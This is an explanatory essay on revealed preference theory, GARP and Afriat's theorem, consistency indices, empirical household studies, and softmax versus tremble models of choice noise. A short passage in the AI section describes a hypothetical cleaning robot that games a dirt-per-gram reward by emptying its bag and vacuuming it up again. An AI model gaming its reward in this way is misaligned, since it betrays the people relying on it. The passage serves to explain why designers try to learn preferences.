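# Inferring preferences from choices: consistency, noise and the influence of the situation

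## How a choice becomes evidence of a preference

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they choose. Economists use shopping records and laboratory choices, psychologists use behaviour in experiments, and designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use people's demonstrations and ratings. The task is difficult in all three fields because choices also depend on people's beliefs, their circumstances and how carefully they choose, so the same choice can come from quite different wants.

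Suppose a woman eats in a canteen that serves salad and burgers. She buys salad on nine working days and a burger on the tenth. The first nine choices suggest that she prefers salad. The tenth has at least six possible explanations, and each implies a different prediction.

| Why she bought the burger | What she will probably do afterwards |
|---|---|
| A slip: she took the wrong tray | Buy salad on day eleven, with a stray burger now and then; she would swap if someone pointed out the mistake |
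| A false belief that the salad had run out | Buy salad as soon as someone tells her there is some left |
| A taste for variety | Buy another burger after the next long run of salads |
| A changed preference | Go on buying burgers |
| A long queue for salad | Buy salad on quiet days and a burger on busy ones |
| A colleague watching | Buy a burger in that colleague's company and salad when alone |

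The ten receipts are consistent with every row of the table. Ten more would soon show whether her preference had changed, but receipts don't record queues or colleagues, so an observer who has only receipts might never be able to distinguish the influence of either from a run of mistakes. *Identification* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would settle what the preferences are. Here the answer depends on what the observer records besides the purchase.

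The readings also have different implications for what would please her. A friend who fetches her lunch should bring a burger if her preference has changed and salad if the burger was a slip. Salad is also right if the queue put her off, since the friend will do the waiting. The watching colleague is the hardest case. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), an article in *Economics and Philosophy*, gives a starker example. It is a truism that someone who joins a riot against the government would rather riot than not, but it does not follow that they want a change of government, because they may simply think it dangerous to stay out of it.

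### The basic terms

To *prefer* salad to a burger is to rank the salad higher, though people disagree about what such a ranking consists of. A *revealed preference* is a ranking that an observer infers from what someone chose when other options were available.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the person prefers, so u(salad) > u(burger) means that the person prefers salad. The function is *ordinal* if only the order of the numbers has meaning. The economists Hicks and Allen, writing in *Economica* in the 1930s, illustrated this with five successively better positions, which one can number 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. A person's behaviour fits each series equally well. The steps are all equal in the first series, while in the second the last step is three times the first. An observer could not tell from choices between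 sure things which series is right.

A *cardinal* utility function also gives meaning to the sizes of the steps between options. Economists usually obtain one from choices between gambles. Suppose the woman ranks salad above soup and soup above a burger. Set u(salad) = 1 and u(burger) = 0, then offer her either soup for certain or a ticket that yields salad with probability p and a burger otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, and if she weighs utilities by their probabilities, then u(soup) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Only the zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary. This modest gain in information depends on the psychological assumption that she weighs utilities by their probabilities when she decides.

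The machine-learning counterpart of a utility function is a *reward function*, R(s, a), which gives a number for each action a in each state s. The state might include the hour, the length of the queue and what she ate yesterday. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. One might estimate from the ten receipts that her policy is to buy salad with probability 0.9, but this describes her behaviour and does not by itself imply anything about what she wants.

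*Choice noise* is variation in choices that the observer's model does not explain, whatever its cause. What counts as noise therefore depends on the model. An observer who ignores queues will treat the woman's choices on busy days as noise, while one who times the queues can explain them. The *situation* is the set of circumstances that affect a choice without changing the outcomes on offer, such as a default, an onlooker or time pressure. The watching colleague is part of the situation as long as the woman gets the same lunch either way. The queue is not, because salad after a fifteen-minute wait is a different outcome from salad at once.

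Where this boundary falls depends on how the outcomes are described. If the woman wants her colleague's good opinion, then "a burger and my colleague's good opinion" is an outcome, and her choice of it looks like an ordinary preference. An observer who is free to redescribe outcomes can explain any apparent inconsistency in this way, so no behaviour would count against the claim that she chooses consistently.

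### What stands between a preference and a choice

A choice depends on the chooser's preferences, her beliefs, the options she notices and how she picks among them. To infer any one of these from her behaviour, an observer has to assume something about the others.

A change in beliefs can change a choice even when preferences stay the same. Suppose the woman's utility is 10 for a fresh salad, −20 for a spoilt salad and 4 for a burger, and she believes the salad is fresh with probability q. The expected utility of the salad is 10q − 20(1 − q), or 30q − 20, which exceeds 4 only if q is above 0.8. So she buys the salad when she is 90 per cent sure it is fresh and the burger when she is 70 per cent sure. An observer who assumes she is certain the salad is fresh will wrongly conclude from her choice of the burger that its utility to her is more than 10.

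Attention can mislead an observer in a similar way. Suppose a diner takes a burger from a counter with burgers, salad, soup and curry, but takes salad when the counter has only burgers and salad. If she considers every dish each time, no fixed strict ranking produces both choices. But suppose she overlooks some dishes, and removing an overlooked dish does not change which others she notices. Removing the soup and curry changed her choice, so she must have noticed at least one of them on the full counter. She still took the burger, so she prefers burgers to soup, curry or both. Her choices do not show whether she prefers burgers to salad, although an observer who assumed she considered every dish would infer a ranking from either one.

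How a person chooses affects what we can infer about their preferences, even when their beliefs are accurate and they are paying full attention. If a diner takes the first acceptable dish along a counter, the choice mostly reflects the order in which the kitchen set out the dishes.

### Samuelson's programme

The best-known attempt to keep such psychology out of economics is the American economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 article, *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. It opens by describing how economists had stopped assuming that utility was measurable and relied only on the rates at which a consumer would trade one good for another. Samuelson extended the doubt to those rates. He argued that if nobody can know utility by introspection, many will deny that anyone can know the rates that way either, and so "vestigial traces" of utility remained in the most modern theory. He hoped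 to base the theory of demand on purchases alone.

Ten years later, Samuelson described the method as a comparison of what different combinations of goods cost at different prices. Suppose salads cost £4 and burgers £7, and the woman spends £23 on four salads and a burger for the week. She could have bought five salads for £20 but did not, so her choice reveals a preference for the mixed basket. In general, if she buys basket x at prices p when basket y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x), her purchase reveals a preference for x over y.

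According to Econlib, an online economics reference, Samuelson wanted to be able to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left them better off. The canteen example shows how this can work. Both dishes now cost £5 and the woman has £25. She could still buy her old basket, which costs exactly £25, but she buys three salads and two burgers instead. At the old prices these would have cost £26, more than she spent. By her own ranking, she is at least as well off as before. This conclusion doesn't require asking her how she felt, but it does assume that her ranking stayed the same from one week to the next. Under the "changed preference" reading of the tenth day, that assumption is false.

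The encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference* reports Houthakker's proof that a consumer's demand can come from a preference ordering if and only if the purchases satisfy a consistency condition that excludes cycles of revealed preference. If a continuity condition also holds, a utility function fits the purchases. The approach, which was meant to do without utility, is thus logically equivalent to utility theory. Samuelson probably lost little by this. *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati, 2019) reviews his writings from his doctoral years at Harvard and finds that he favoured an ordinal-utility approach from about the middle of 1938. Moscati therefore considers the common picture of a young behaviourist out to abolish utility mistaken. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared maximisation in economics with a ball that rolls down a slope "as if" to minimise a mathematical quantity. Physicists can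 use that description to make predictions without supposing that the ball has aims.

### A pattern of choice or a state of mind

Unlike balls, people may really have the aims we attribute to them. Two accounts differ over whether "preference" refers to such aims. On the *behavioural* account, saying that the woman prefers salad to burgers means that she does, or would, choose salad when she can have either. On the *mental* account, her preference is a state of mind that, together with her beliefs, causes the choice.

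The philosopher Daniel Hausman is a leading defender of the mental account. He takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, which ranks options in the light of everything the person finds relevant. His simplest argument is that choices can rest on false beliefs. If a woman buys a burger because she wrongly thinks the salad has run out, we can't conclude that she prefers burgers. People also have preferences about things they can't choose. A voter may prefer that one candidate win, though no single voter picks the winner. That preference explains her vote and helps predict how she will vote in later elections with other candidates. Saying that she voted for him because she preferred voting for him explains nothing. Physicists treat electrons as real because successful theories refer to them, and Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that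 economists should treat preferences and beliefs the same way.

The fullest recent defence of the behavioural account is *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Thoma accepts part of the argument from false belief. Economists do have to describe the options as the chooser sees them, so the woman who thinks the salad has gone chooses from a counter without salad. This brings in her beliefs, but preference can still be nothing more than choice among the options described in this way.

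One reason to leave the causes of choices unspecified is generality. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose from habit, impulse, obligation and calculation, and that researchers have fruitfully applied the same models to rats and pigeons. If the choices are consistent, an economist can represent them all in the same way without specifying what caused them.

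Thoma's more original argument starts from her own breakfast. One morning she drinks coffee and the next morning tea, with both in the house on both days. A flatmate can easily explain this by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted calm nerves. If he models her choices with only the outcomes "coffee" and "tea", he finds a contradiction. She was not indifferent, since she would have made the same choices even if he had misplaced the drink she wanted. So he must include the meeting in the outcomes, and then the quality of the tea, the supply of milk and whether she is late. Thoma doubts that people have an attitude to every such combination. They have broad attitudes, such as a liking for the taste of coffee, and weighing these may lead straight to a choice without a detailed ranking. The detailed preferences in the model are then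 best understood as a record of choices, from which an observer can infer the broad attitudes that explain them.

Some object that such a record explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that a theory can explain without naming a cause, by bringing many separate facts under one pattern. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, holds that the recent defences fail. Hausman answers Thoma that actual choices are no more detailed than attitudes. A person may only ever have chosen coffee on one day and tea on another, and a sore throat could upset any pattern an observer had found. To say what she *would* choose is to credit her with a disposition to choose it if she believed it was on offer, and Hausman thinks that in a human being this disposition is a mental preference.

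The two sides are closer than their labels suggest on the narrower question of what a choice is evidence for. Both need to know what the woman believed was on the counter. Thoma includes that belief in the description of her options, while Hausman treats it as separate from her preference, and neither can learn it from the receipt. They differ over how far the inference extends. A record of choices alone is good enough to predict her later lunches in the same canteen. Predicting what she would want in a different canteen, or deciding what to bring her when she cannot choose for herself, requires knowing the attitudes behind her choices, such as her liking for salad and her dislike of queues. Thoma agrees that those attitudes are mental, so the mental account seems better for this purpose, at least for the broad attitudes.

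### Why designers of AI systems took up the inference

The designers came to the problem because it is hard to specify what a machine should do. In reinforcement learning, a standard way to train a machine to act, a programmer supplies a reward function and a training procedure searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The reward is easy to write down in chess, where a win can earn one point, but hard to write down for most tasks that people care about. Suppose a programmer rewards a cleaning robot for each gram of dirt it picks up. A policy of emptying the bag onto the carpet and vacuuming again will outscore one that leaves the floor clean. The programmer can add a penalty for emptying the bag, but the robot could still break a vase, wake a sleeping baby or vacuum up a letter under the sofa. Anything the programmer leaves out has no effect on the reward, so training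 may produce a policy that sacrifices it for a trivial gain elsewhere.

People can often show what they want, or recognise it, without being able to write a formula for it. So in *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers start with a person's behaviour and look for a formula, called a reward function, under which that behaviour makes sense. Other methods start with a person's judgements about which of two results is better.

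The tenth lunch is also a problem for anyone designing software to order the woman's lunch based on her ten receipts. If the designer treats every purchase as deliberate, the software may order a burger one day in ten. If the designer treats the burger as a slip, the software will order salad every day. That is also right if she bought the burger to avoid the queue, because she no longer has to wait in it. Researchers have since proved that behaviour alone does not determine the reward function, so the designer has to assume something about how she chooses. A wrong assumption is harder to catch here than in economics. If an economist misreads the tenth day and makes a poor forecast, the next week's receipts will correct it. Once the software places the orders, the receipts record its choices instead of hers.

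## Tests of whether choices fit a single utility function

Houthakker's consistency condition concerns what a consumer would buy at every possible set of prices, but nobody has a record that complete. Economists usually have a few dozen purchases per person. In 1967 Sydney Afriat published a test of whether a finite list of purchases could have come from someone maximising a single utility function.

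### The axiom and Afriat's theorem

Economists now state his condition as the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). Suppose a shopper buys basket x₁ at prices p₁, basket x₂ at prices p₂ and so on. As in Samuelson's method, she reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ if she could have afforded xⱼ when she bought xᵢ (pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ). The preference is strict if xⱼ would have cost less. Preferences can also form chains. If she reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂ and for x₂ over x₃, she indirectly reveals one for x₁ over x₃, even if she could not have afforded x₃ when she bought x₁. Her purchases satisfy GARP if, whenever she reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ, directly or through a chain, she does not directly reveal a strict preference for xⱼ over xᵢ.

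Suppose bread costs £1 a loaf and cheese £2 a piece, and a shopper buys two loaves and five cheeses for £12. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys five loaves and two cheeses, again for £12, so she buys more of each food in the week when it is more expensive. The second basket would have cost 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = £9 in the first week, and the first basket would have cost 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = £9 in the second. Each week she chose one basket when the other was £3 cheaper, so her purchases violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

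By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if and only if some continuous, strictly increasing utility function fits it. A function fits if it gives each basket the buyer chose at least as much utility as any other basket the buyer could have afforded at the time.

One direction is easy to prove. If she maximises a utility function u, any basket she reveals she prefers has at least as much utility as the alternative. Its utility is strictly higher if the alternative was cheaper, because she could have bought the alternative and spent the change on extra food. No utility function fits her bread and cheese choices, because u(x₁) would have to be both higher and lower than u(x₂).

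For the other direction, Afriat built a utility function out of the purchases themselves. He looked for two numbers for each purchase i: a utility level Vᵢ, and a positive number λᵢ for the extra utility that another pound would bring at that point. For every pair of purchases these numbers must satisfy

Vⱼ ≤ Vᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

The right-hand side is an estimate of the utility of basket j, made from purchase i by converting the difference in cost into utility. The estimates can be too high but never too low. Given such numbers, define the utility of any basket x as the lowest of its estimates:

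U(x) = minᵢ [Vᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ)].

The inequalities ensure that U(xᵢ) = Vᵢ. For any basket x she could have afforded instead of xᵢ, pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) is zero or negative, so the utility of x is at most Vᵢ, the utility of xᵢ.

The last step is to show that the numbers exist whenever GARP holds. Roughly, when there are no contradictory cycles, one can order the baskets and work through them, choosing each V and λ to fit those already chosen. This is impossible in the bread and cheese example because the inequalities become V₂ ≤ V₁ − 3λ₁ and V₁ ≤ V₂ − 3λ₂, so each level would have to be lower than the other.

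### Scoring a contradiction

A single contradictory pair of choices violates GARP, however small the sums involved, so researchers also measure how far a person's choices are from satisfying it. The most common measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. Researchers calculate it by multiplying every budget by the same factor e before looking for revealed preferences. A purchase then reveals a preference over another basket only if that basket would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which no contradictions remain, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. In the example, the rejected basket always cost 9/12 of what the shopper spent, so her index is 0.75.

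The *money pump index* measures what a trader could gain from her habits. The trader buys five loaves and two cheeses for £9 in the first week, and two loaves and five cheeses for £9 in the second. He sells her each basket in the week when she pays £12 for it, making £6 out of the £24 she spends, or 25 per cent. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses both of these measures and two others.

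| Index | What it measures | Value for the bread and cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency | The largest share of every budget at which the contradictions disappear | 0.75 |
| Money pump | The money a trader could extract, as a share of spending | 25% |
| Houtman–Maks | The largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another | 50% |
| Minimum cost | The cheapest set of revealed preferences to discard, as a share of spending | 12.5% |

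The indices give quite different values but mostly rank people similarly by consistency. In the data of Chen and colleagues, the average correlation between the indices was 0.81.

A careful reading of an efficiency score of 0.75 is that some utility function ranks each basket the shopper bought above every basket that was more than 25 per cent cheaper. Many economists instead take the score to mean that she wastes a quarter of her money. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal she could have reached for less. That goal can't be her utility, since no utility function fits her choices. If her goal was to own the same baskets, the score can still misstate the waste. In his example, a shopper who scores 0.8 could have bought the same two baskets for 35 per cent less, rather than 20 per cent, by buying each at the other's prices.

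### Why a pass can mean little

Suppose the shopper had bought the two baskets the other way round, with five loaves and two cheeses at the first week's prices and two loaves and five cheeses at the second's. She would have spent £9 each week, while the other basket would have cost £12. These purchases satisfy GARP, so at least one utility function fits them. One example is the smaller of b + 2c and 2b + c, where b is the number of loaves and c the number of cheeses, which gives both baskets a utility of 9. But Afriat's inequalities also hold with V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 0, or with V₁ = 0 and V₂ = 1. Her purchases are consistent with preferring either basket or being indifferent, because she could not afford either one when she bought the other.

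Someone who chooses at random can also pass. Suppose a shopper with the original £12 budgets picks a random point on each week's budget line. She contradicts herself only if she buys more than four cheeses in the first week and more than four loaves in the second, out of a possible six each time. Each event has a probability of one third, so she passes eight times in nine. If prices had stayed the same and only her income had changed, she could not have failed.

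The test is harder to pass with more choices, as long as the budget lines cross. Researchers therefore simulate random choices on the same budgets to find the score expected by chance. In Chen and colleagues' study, volunteers averaged 0.941 in an experiment with 22 decisions, compared with 0.635 for random choices. Their supermarket purchases averaged 0.946, but random purchases on those budgets averaged 0.847. A score of 0.85 would therefore be no better than chance for the supermarket purchases, though well above chance in the experiment.

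Echenique shows that even this comparison can miss a difference between two sets of budgets. Imagine a woman who spends 98 per cent of her money on beans one week and 1 per cent each on rice and lentils. The next week her tastes change, and she spends 98 per cent on lentils and 1 per cent on each of the other two. In the first week lentils are a tenth of the price of the other foods. If beans are the cheap food in the second week, her purchases contradict each other badly and she scores about 0.2. If rice is the cheap food instead, there is no contradiction and she scores 1, though her tastes are just as unstable. The two sets of budgets are the same except that the foods are relabelled, so random choices would score the same on both, and a researcher could not detect the difference by simulating them.

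The index also depends much more on how bad the contradictions are than on how common they are. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice follows one set of tastes in nine periods out of ten and Bob switches every period, yet both score 0.8. This seems a serious problem for ranking people by their scores, but less so if everyone faces the same budgets and the researcher reports several indices, as Echenique recommends.

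### What a failure could mean

A shopper can produce a violation by choosing badly with stable preferences, or by choosing perfectly while their preferences change between purchases. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, illustrate both explanations with the same pair of purchases and note that the data cannot show which is correct. The ten canteen receipts had the same limitation.

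Crawford and Pless nevertheless treat violations as poor choices, because they can then measure the cost without knowing anyone's preferences. They use daily barcode scans from 1,664 Danish households in 2015. The average efficiency was 0.51, which they interpret as a loss of almost half the budget. Two earlier studies that added up purchases by month found averages of 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless attribute most of the gap to having about five times as many observations per household, which gave them more chances to detect a contradiction.

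There are reasons to doubt that Danes waste half their grocery money. A household buys only a few products on any one day, so about 98 per cent of the prices were missing, and the researchers filled them in with random draws from the prices they had seen for each product. Households also keep stocks at home, so what they buy on a given day depends partly on what has run out. Suppose soap costs £3 and kitchen paper £2 on Monday, and the prices swap on Tuesday. Someone who runs out of soap on Monday and of paper on Tuesday will buy each at £3 and violate GARP, though she has done nothing foolish. Crawford and Pless respond to the general worry about daily data by noting that scores were higher in households reporting more stress or anxiety, which would be odd if the scores were only an artefact of such data. That is some evidence that the scores reflect something about the households, though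 not necessarily waste.

Whether a test rejects utility maximisation can depend on the kind of error the analyst allows for. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, re-examined a widely used experiment in which the standard test rejects utility maximisation for most participants. They could no longer reject it when they allowed for participants misreading the prices by amounts that average out to zero, but they rejected it strongly when they allowed only for slips in carrying out a choice.

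Some apparent failures involve no error. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest is offered a bowl of fruit. If there is one apple left, she politely takes nothing. If there are two, she takes one. No ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" produces both choices. Yet she may like apples just as much on both occasions, because the menu changes what taking an apple means, and it is greedy only when the apple is the last one.

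The diner who overlooked some dishes made the same pattern of choices, so an observer who saw only the menus and the choices could not tell whether manners or inattention produced it. To treat the guest as consistent, the observer has to describe the options as "the last apple" and "an apple that leaves one for somebody else". Because redescribing the options can make any choices consistent, this redescription is justified only if it predicts something new, for instance that she will take the last apple when alone in the kitchen.

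A GARP test therefore always jointly tests the assumptions that the person has a stable ranking and that the researcher has described the options as the person sees them. A well-designed experiment makes the second assumption more plausible, because everyone sees the same screen with the prices clearly displayed.

### Consistency and wealth in Dutch households

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The participants were 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, they divided points between two accounts by clicking on a budget line. Each account had an even chance of paying out, and the slope of the line set how many points in one account a participant gave up for a point in the other. The computer drew a new line for each round and, at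 the end, picked one round at random to be paid at €0.25 a point.

The average efficiency score was 0.881. Young participants scored 5.1 percentage points higher than old ones, and those with high incomes scored 3.3 points higher than those with low incomes. People with more education also scored higher. Berkeley students and staff had averaged 0.954 in an earlier version, which was harder because it had 50 rounds.

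Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of whoever managed the household's money. In their main sample of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 per cent more wealth, and other versions of the analysis gave 15 to 19 per cent. These figures compare households of similar income, education, occupation and family make-up. Also controlling for past income, tolerance of risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan barely changed them. The researchers conclude that the experiment measures a general decision-making ability that also helps people build wealth.

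The association is large and seems fairly robust, but it is weaker evidence for a *general* ability. The study measured consistency only once, and managing more money may make people better at dividing points between accounts. In addition, 624 of the participants had taken part in a separate experiment on risk, which other economists had used to estimate how often each person chose at random. Both measures predicted wealth to some extent, but the correlation between them was only 0.178. We might expect a higher correlation if both reflected the same ability.

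### The same people in an experiment and a supermarket

Chen and colleagues tested the idea of a general ability more directly. They worked with a chain of over 400 supermarkets in southern China and selected customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. Of these customers, 1,055 took part in an experiment at a nearby store in 2021. They made 22 decisions much like those in the Dutch study, except that everyone faced the same budgets and chose from 11 possible divisions. The researchers could then score each person on both the portfolio decisions and the monthly purchases.

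How consistently people divided tokens between accounts did not predict how consistently they bought food. The correlation between the two efficiency scores was −0.011. The other three indices gave correlations between −0.007 and 0.050, none distinguishable from zero.

A second experiment, with another 302 customers, tested whether this was because risk and food are different subjects. Participants made 22 decisions in each of three tasks. They divided tokens between two risky accounts, tokens between themselves and a stranger, and 50 yuan between ham and tomatoes. The correlation in efficiency was 0.412 between the risk and sharing tasks, 0.305 between risk and food, and 0.254 between sharing and food. So consistency carries over across subjects when the tasks look alike and people do them in one sitting. Comparing the ham and tomato choices with customers' real grocery purchases would have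 been most informative, but most of these customers shopped too rarely for the researchers to do so.

Consistency scores were less strongly correlated within the supermarket. Among 822 customers, the correlations between scores for different pairs of foods were 0.173, −0.046 and 0.096. For 938 customers with four years of records, the researchers split the years into two pairs in each of the three possible ways. The correlations between scores for the two pairs of years were 0.112, 0.186 and 0.143.

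These low figures explain part of the main result, since a score that correlates so weakly with itself can't correlate strongly with anything else, but they probably don't explain all of it. If both scores measured a single ability, and the supermarket score's correlation with itself were 0.15 and the experimental score's 0.4, the usual formula for noisy measures would predict a correlation of about √(0.15 × 0.4) = 0.24 between them. In a sample of 1,055, chance would very rarely reduce that to the observed −0.011.

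Chen and colleagues consider four explanations. The first is that supermarket purchases are more random. They shuffled each person's spending shares across budgets and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. By this standard, 77 per cent of people were approximately maximising a utility function in the experiment, but only 23 per cent in the supermarket. Those who met the standard in the experiment were no more likely than the others to meet it in the supermarket.

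Another explanation is that the researchers score shoppers on budgets the shoppers never see. To build these budgets, the researchers averaged the prices of all the meat each person bought in a month, did the same for vegetables, and assumed that her choice between the two did not depend on anything else she bought. A shopper comparing pork with chicken is making a different choice from the one between meat and vegetables that the researchers score.

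Tastes may also shift. Purchases in spring were hard to reconcile with those in autumn and winter, partly because people moved towards vegetables, and purchases at mealtimes differed from those at other hours. Wanting more greens in spring is an ordinary seasonal preference, but it lowers a shopper's score. In the experiment, people seem to have learned as they went, since their average score rose from 0.967 in the first 11 decisions to 0.981 in the last 11. Other family members' preferences may also affect the shoppers' scores, since fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,055 lived alone and most of the baskets probably fed several people. Aguiar and Kashaev found in Spanish spending records that the purchases of people living alone fitted a model of consistent planning over time but those of couples did not, which they attribute to the mixing of two people's preferences. In the Chinese data, however,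 larger families did not have lower scores.

The remaining explanation is that people use rules of thumb suited to each setting. In the second experiment, about a quarter of participants kept choosing options near the middle of the list when the two prices were similar. Of those who did this in the risk task, 45 per cent also did it in the sharing task, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Some of the agreement between the tasks may therefore arise because both used the same screen.

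Chen and colleagues conclude that consistency is probably several skills. This fits their finding that frequent shoppers were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the experiment. The result undermines using one score to measure how well someone's choices in general reflect what they want. It is still compatible with the Dutch finding about wealth, since skill at abstract financial puzzles could help people save without helping them buy vegetables.

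### What consistency says about values

A person with clear and lasting values can fail these tests because she eats differently in different seasons, buys for her family, or leaves the last apple out of politeness. She may also fail because people's choices vary even when the question stays the same. A low score is therefore poor evidence that she lacks stable values, and better evidence that no single ranking of the options, as the researcher described them, fits her choices.

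Choices that have little to do with values can also score high. A participant in the Dutch experiment who put every point in the same account in all 25 rounds would score a perfect 1. She would also waste money, since the accounts were equally likely to pay and hers would often be the more expensive one. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants came close to doing this, but many others made milder versions of the mistake. To detect it, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision, with the accounts swapped, and scored the combined set. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This stricter score did not improve the prediction of wealth. They suggest this may be because it is a noisier measure of the same ability.

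Satisfying GARP also doesn't support any particular theory of how people weigh their options. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, had students and a sample of American adults buy payments that depended on coloured balls or simulated share prices, without telling them the probabilities. Most participants satisfied GARP, but the vast majority failed a test of whether they weighted utilities by their own estimates of the probabilities. Cardinal utility usually depends on the assumption that people weight utilities this way.

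A consistent record of choices provides a set of rankings that fit it, and these can help predict choices among similar options. How far the predictions extend depends on why the person was consistent. If she was weighing how much she likes each food, they should hold in another shop, but if she was picking the middle item on a list, they will fail as soon as someone rearranges it.

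## Choices that change when the question stays the same

A shopper may fail a GARP test because her tastes changed between one budget and the next. An experimenter can make that less likely by repeating the same question, but the answers still vary. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) had eight students choose between the gambles in each of ten pairs 20 times over five weeks. Of the 80 combinations of student and pair, only two produced the same answer all 20 times. An observer needs to know why the answers vary to decide what can be inferred from them.

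### Shifting utilities, slips and deliberate mixing

*Random utility* models assume that a person always picks the option with the highest utility at that moment, but that the utilities shift with her mood, her attention or how she perceives the options. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, gave the most widely used version its classic form in 1959, and in the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed it into a standard method of estimating preferences from choices. The same mathematics can describe a group of people with different preferences, each of whom always makes the same choice. A 90 per cent choice rate in data pooled from different people, such as raters who disagree, therefore doesn't show that anyone was unsure.

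A *tremble* is a slip unrelated to utility. In the simplest model, a person follows a fixed ranking 95 per cent of the time and picks at random the other 5 per cent, however much is at stake.

*Deliberate randomization* means varying one's answers on purpose. This can't help someone who weighs utilities by their probabilities, because a coin toss between x and y is worth ½u(x) + ½u(y), which is never more than the better of the two. But it can help someone who is unsure how much to mind risk. Suppose she values a safe gamble at £4 and a risky one at £2 if she is cautious, and the reverse if she is bolder. If she judges each option by the lower of its two values, each gamble is worth £2. A coin toss between them is worth between £2 and £4 whether she is cautious or bold, so she prefers to toss the coin.

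### From random utility to the softmax rule

The *softmax rule*, which economists call the logit, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility. It follows from the random utility model if the momentary shifts in utility have a particular distribution.

Let uᵢ be the stable utility of option i. Each time a person chooses, she compares the totals βuᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random shock drawn independently for each option and each choice. The positive number β is her *sensitivity*, the weight of the stable utilities relative to the shocks. We assume each shock follows the standard extreme-value distribution, so the probability of a shock below z is exp(−e^(−z)). The density is bell-shaped, with a longer tail on the right.

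Suppose the total for option 1 comes to t. The probability density of this is

e^(−(t − βu₁)) · exp(−e^(−(t − βu₁))).

She chooses option 1 if every other total is below t. For option j, the probability of that is exp(−e^(−(t − βuⱼ))). Multiplying all these terms together gives

e^(βu₁) · e^(−t) · exp(−S e^(−t)), where S = Σⱼ e^(βuⱼ), summed over all the options.

To get the probability that she chooses option 1, add this up over every possible t. With the substitution w = e^(−t), the sum becomes a simple integral:

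P(1) = e^(βu₁) ∫₀^∞ e^(−Sw) dw = e^(βu₁) / S.

When there are only two options, x and y, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

ln [P(x) / P(y)] = β [u(x) − u(y)].

If the woman in the canteen buys salad 90 per cent of the time, the odds that she buys it are 9 to 1, so sensitivity times utility gap equals ln 9, or about 2.2. The gap could be 2.2 with a sensitivity of 1, 22 with a sensitivity of 0.1, or 0.22 with a sensitivity of 10. Observing thousands more lunches would make the 90 per cent estimate more precise but would not show which of these combinations is correct.

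An observer can still compare gaps between one person's preferences if her sensitivity stays the same. Suppose she also chooses soup over a burger 75 per cent of the time. The odds are then 3 to 1, and ln 3 is about 1.1, so soup is half as far above a burger as salad is. Comparing one person's gaps with another's is much less reliable, because a colleague who buys salad on 99 days out of 100 may like it more than she does, or may just choose more carefully.

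Because the shocks are independent, the softmax rule keeps the odds of salad against a burger at 9 to 1 whatever else is on offer, which is a well-known problem. If the canteen opens a second counter with identical burgers, the rule predicts that salad's share will fall from 90 per cent to 9/11, or 82 per cent, although she has no more reason to buy a burger than before.

### One choice out of character

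Suppose an observer believes that salad gives the woman 5 more units of utility than a burger and that her sensitivity is 1. The softmax rule gives a burger a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7 per cent. A 5 per cent tremble, spread evenly over the two dishes, gives it 2.5 per cent. If she does buy a burger, her choice is much harder to explain with softmax than with the tremble.

The difference affects how far each observer changes his mind. Suppose each is deciding whether the gap is 5 in favour of salad or 5 in favour of burgers. Under softmax, one burger choice multiplies the odds that the gap favours burgers by 0.9933/0.0067, or about 148. Under the tremble model, it multiplies them by 0.975/0.025, or 39.

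The softmax and tremble models also lead to different conclusions from the ten receipts. In the softmax model with a sensitivity of 1, nine salads and a burger are most probable when the gap is 2.2, and about six times as probable as when the gap is 5. An observer who relied only on the softmax fit would therefore cut his estimate of the gap from 5 to 2.2. In the tremble model, the size of the gap doesn't affect the probabilities, so the observer would still believe that she prefers salad, keep his estimate of how much she prefers it, and attribute the burger to a slip.

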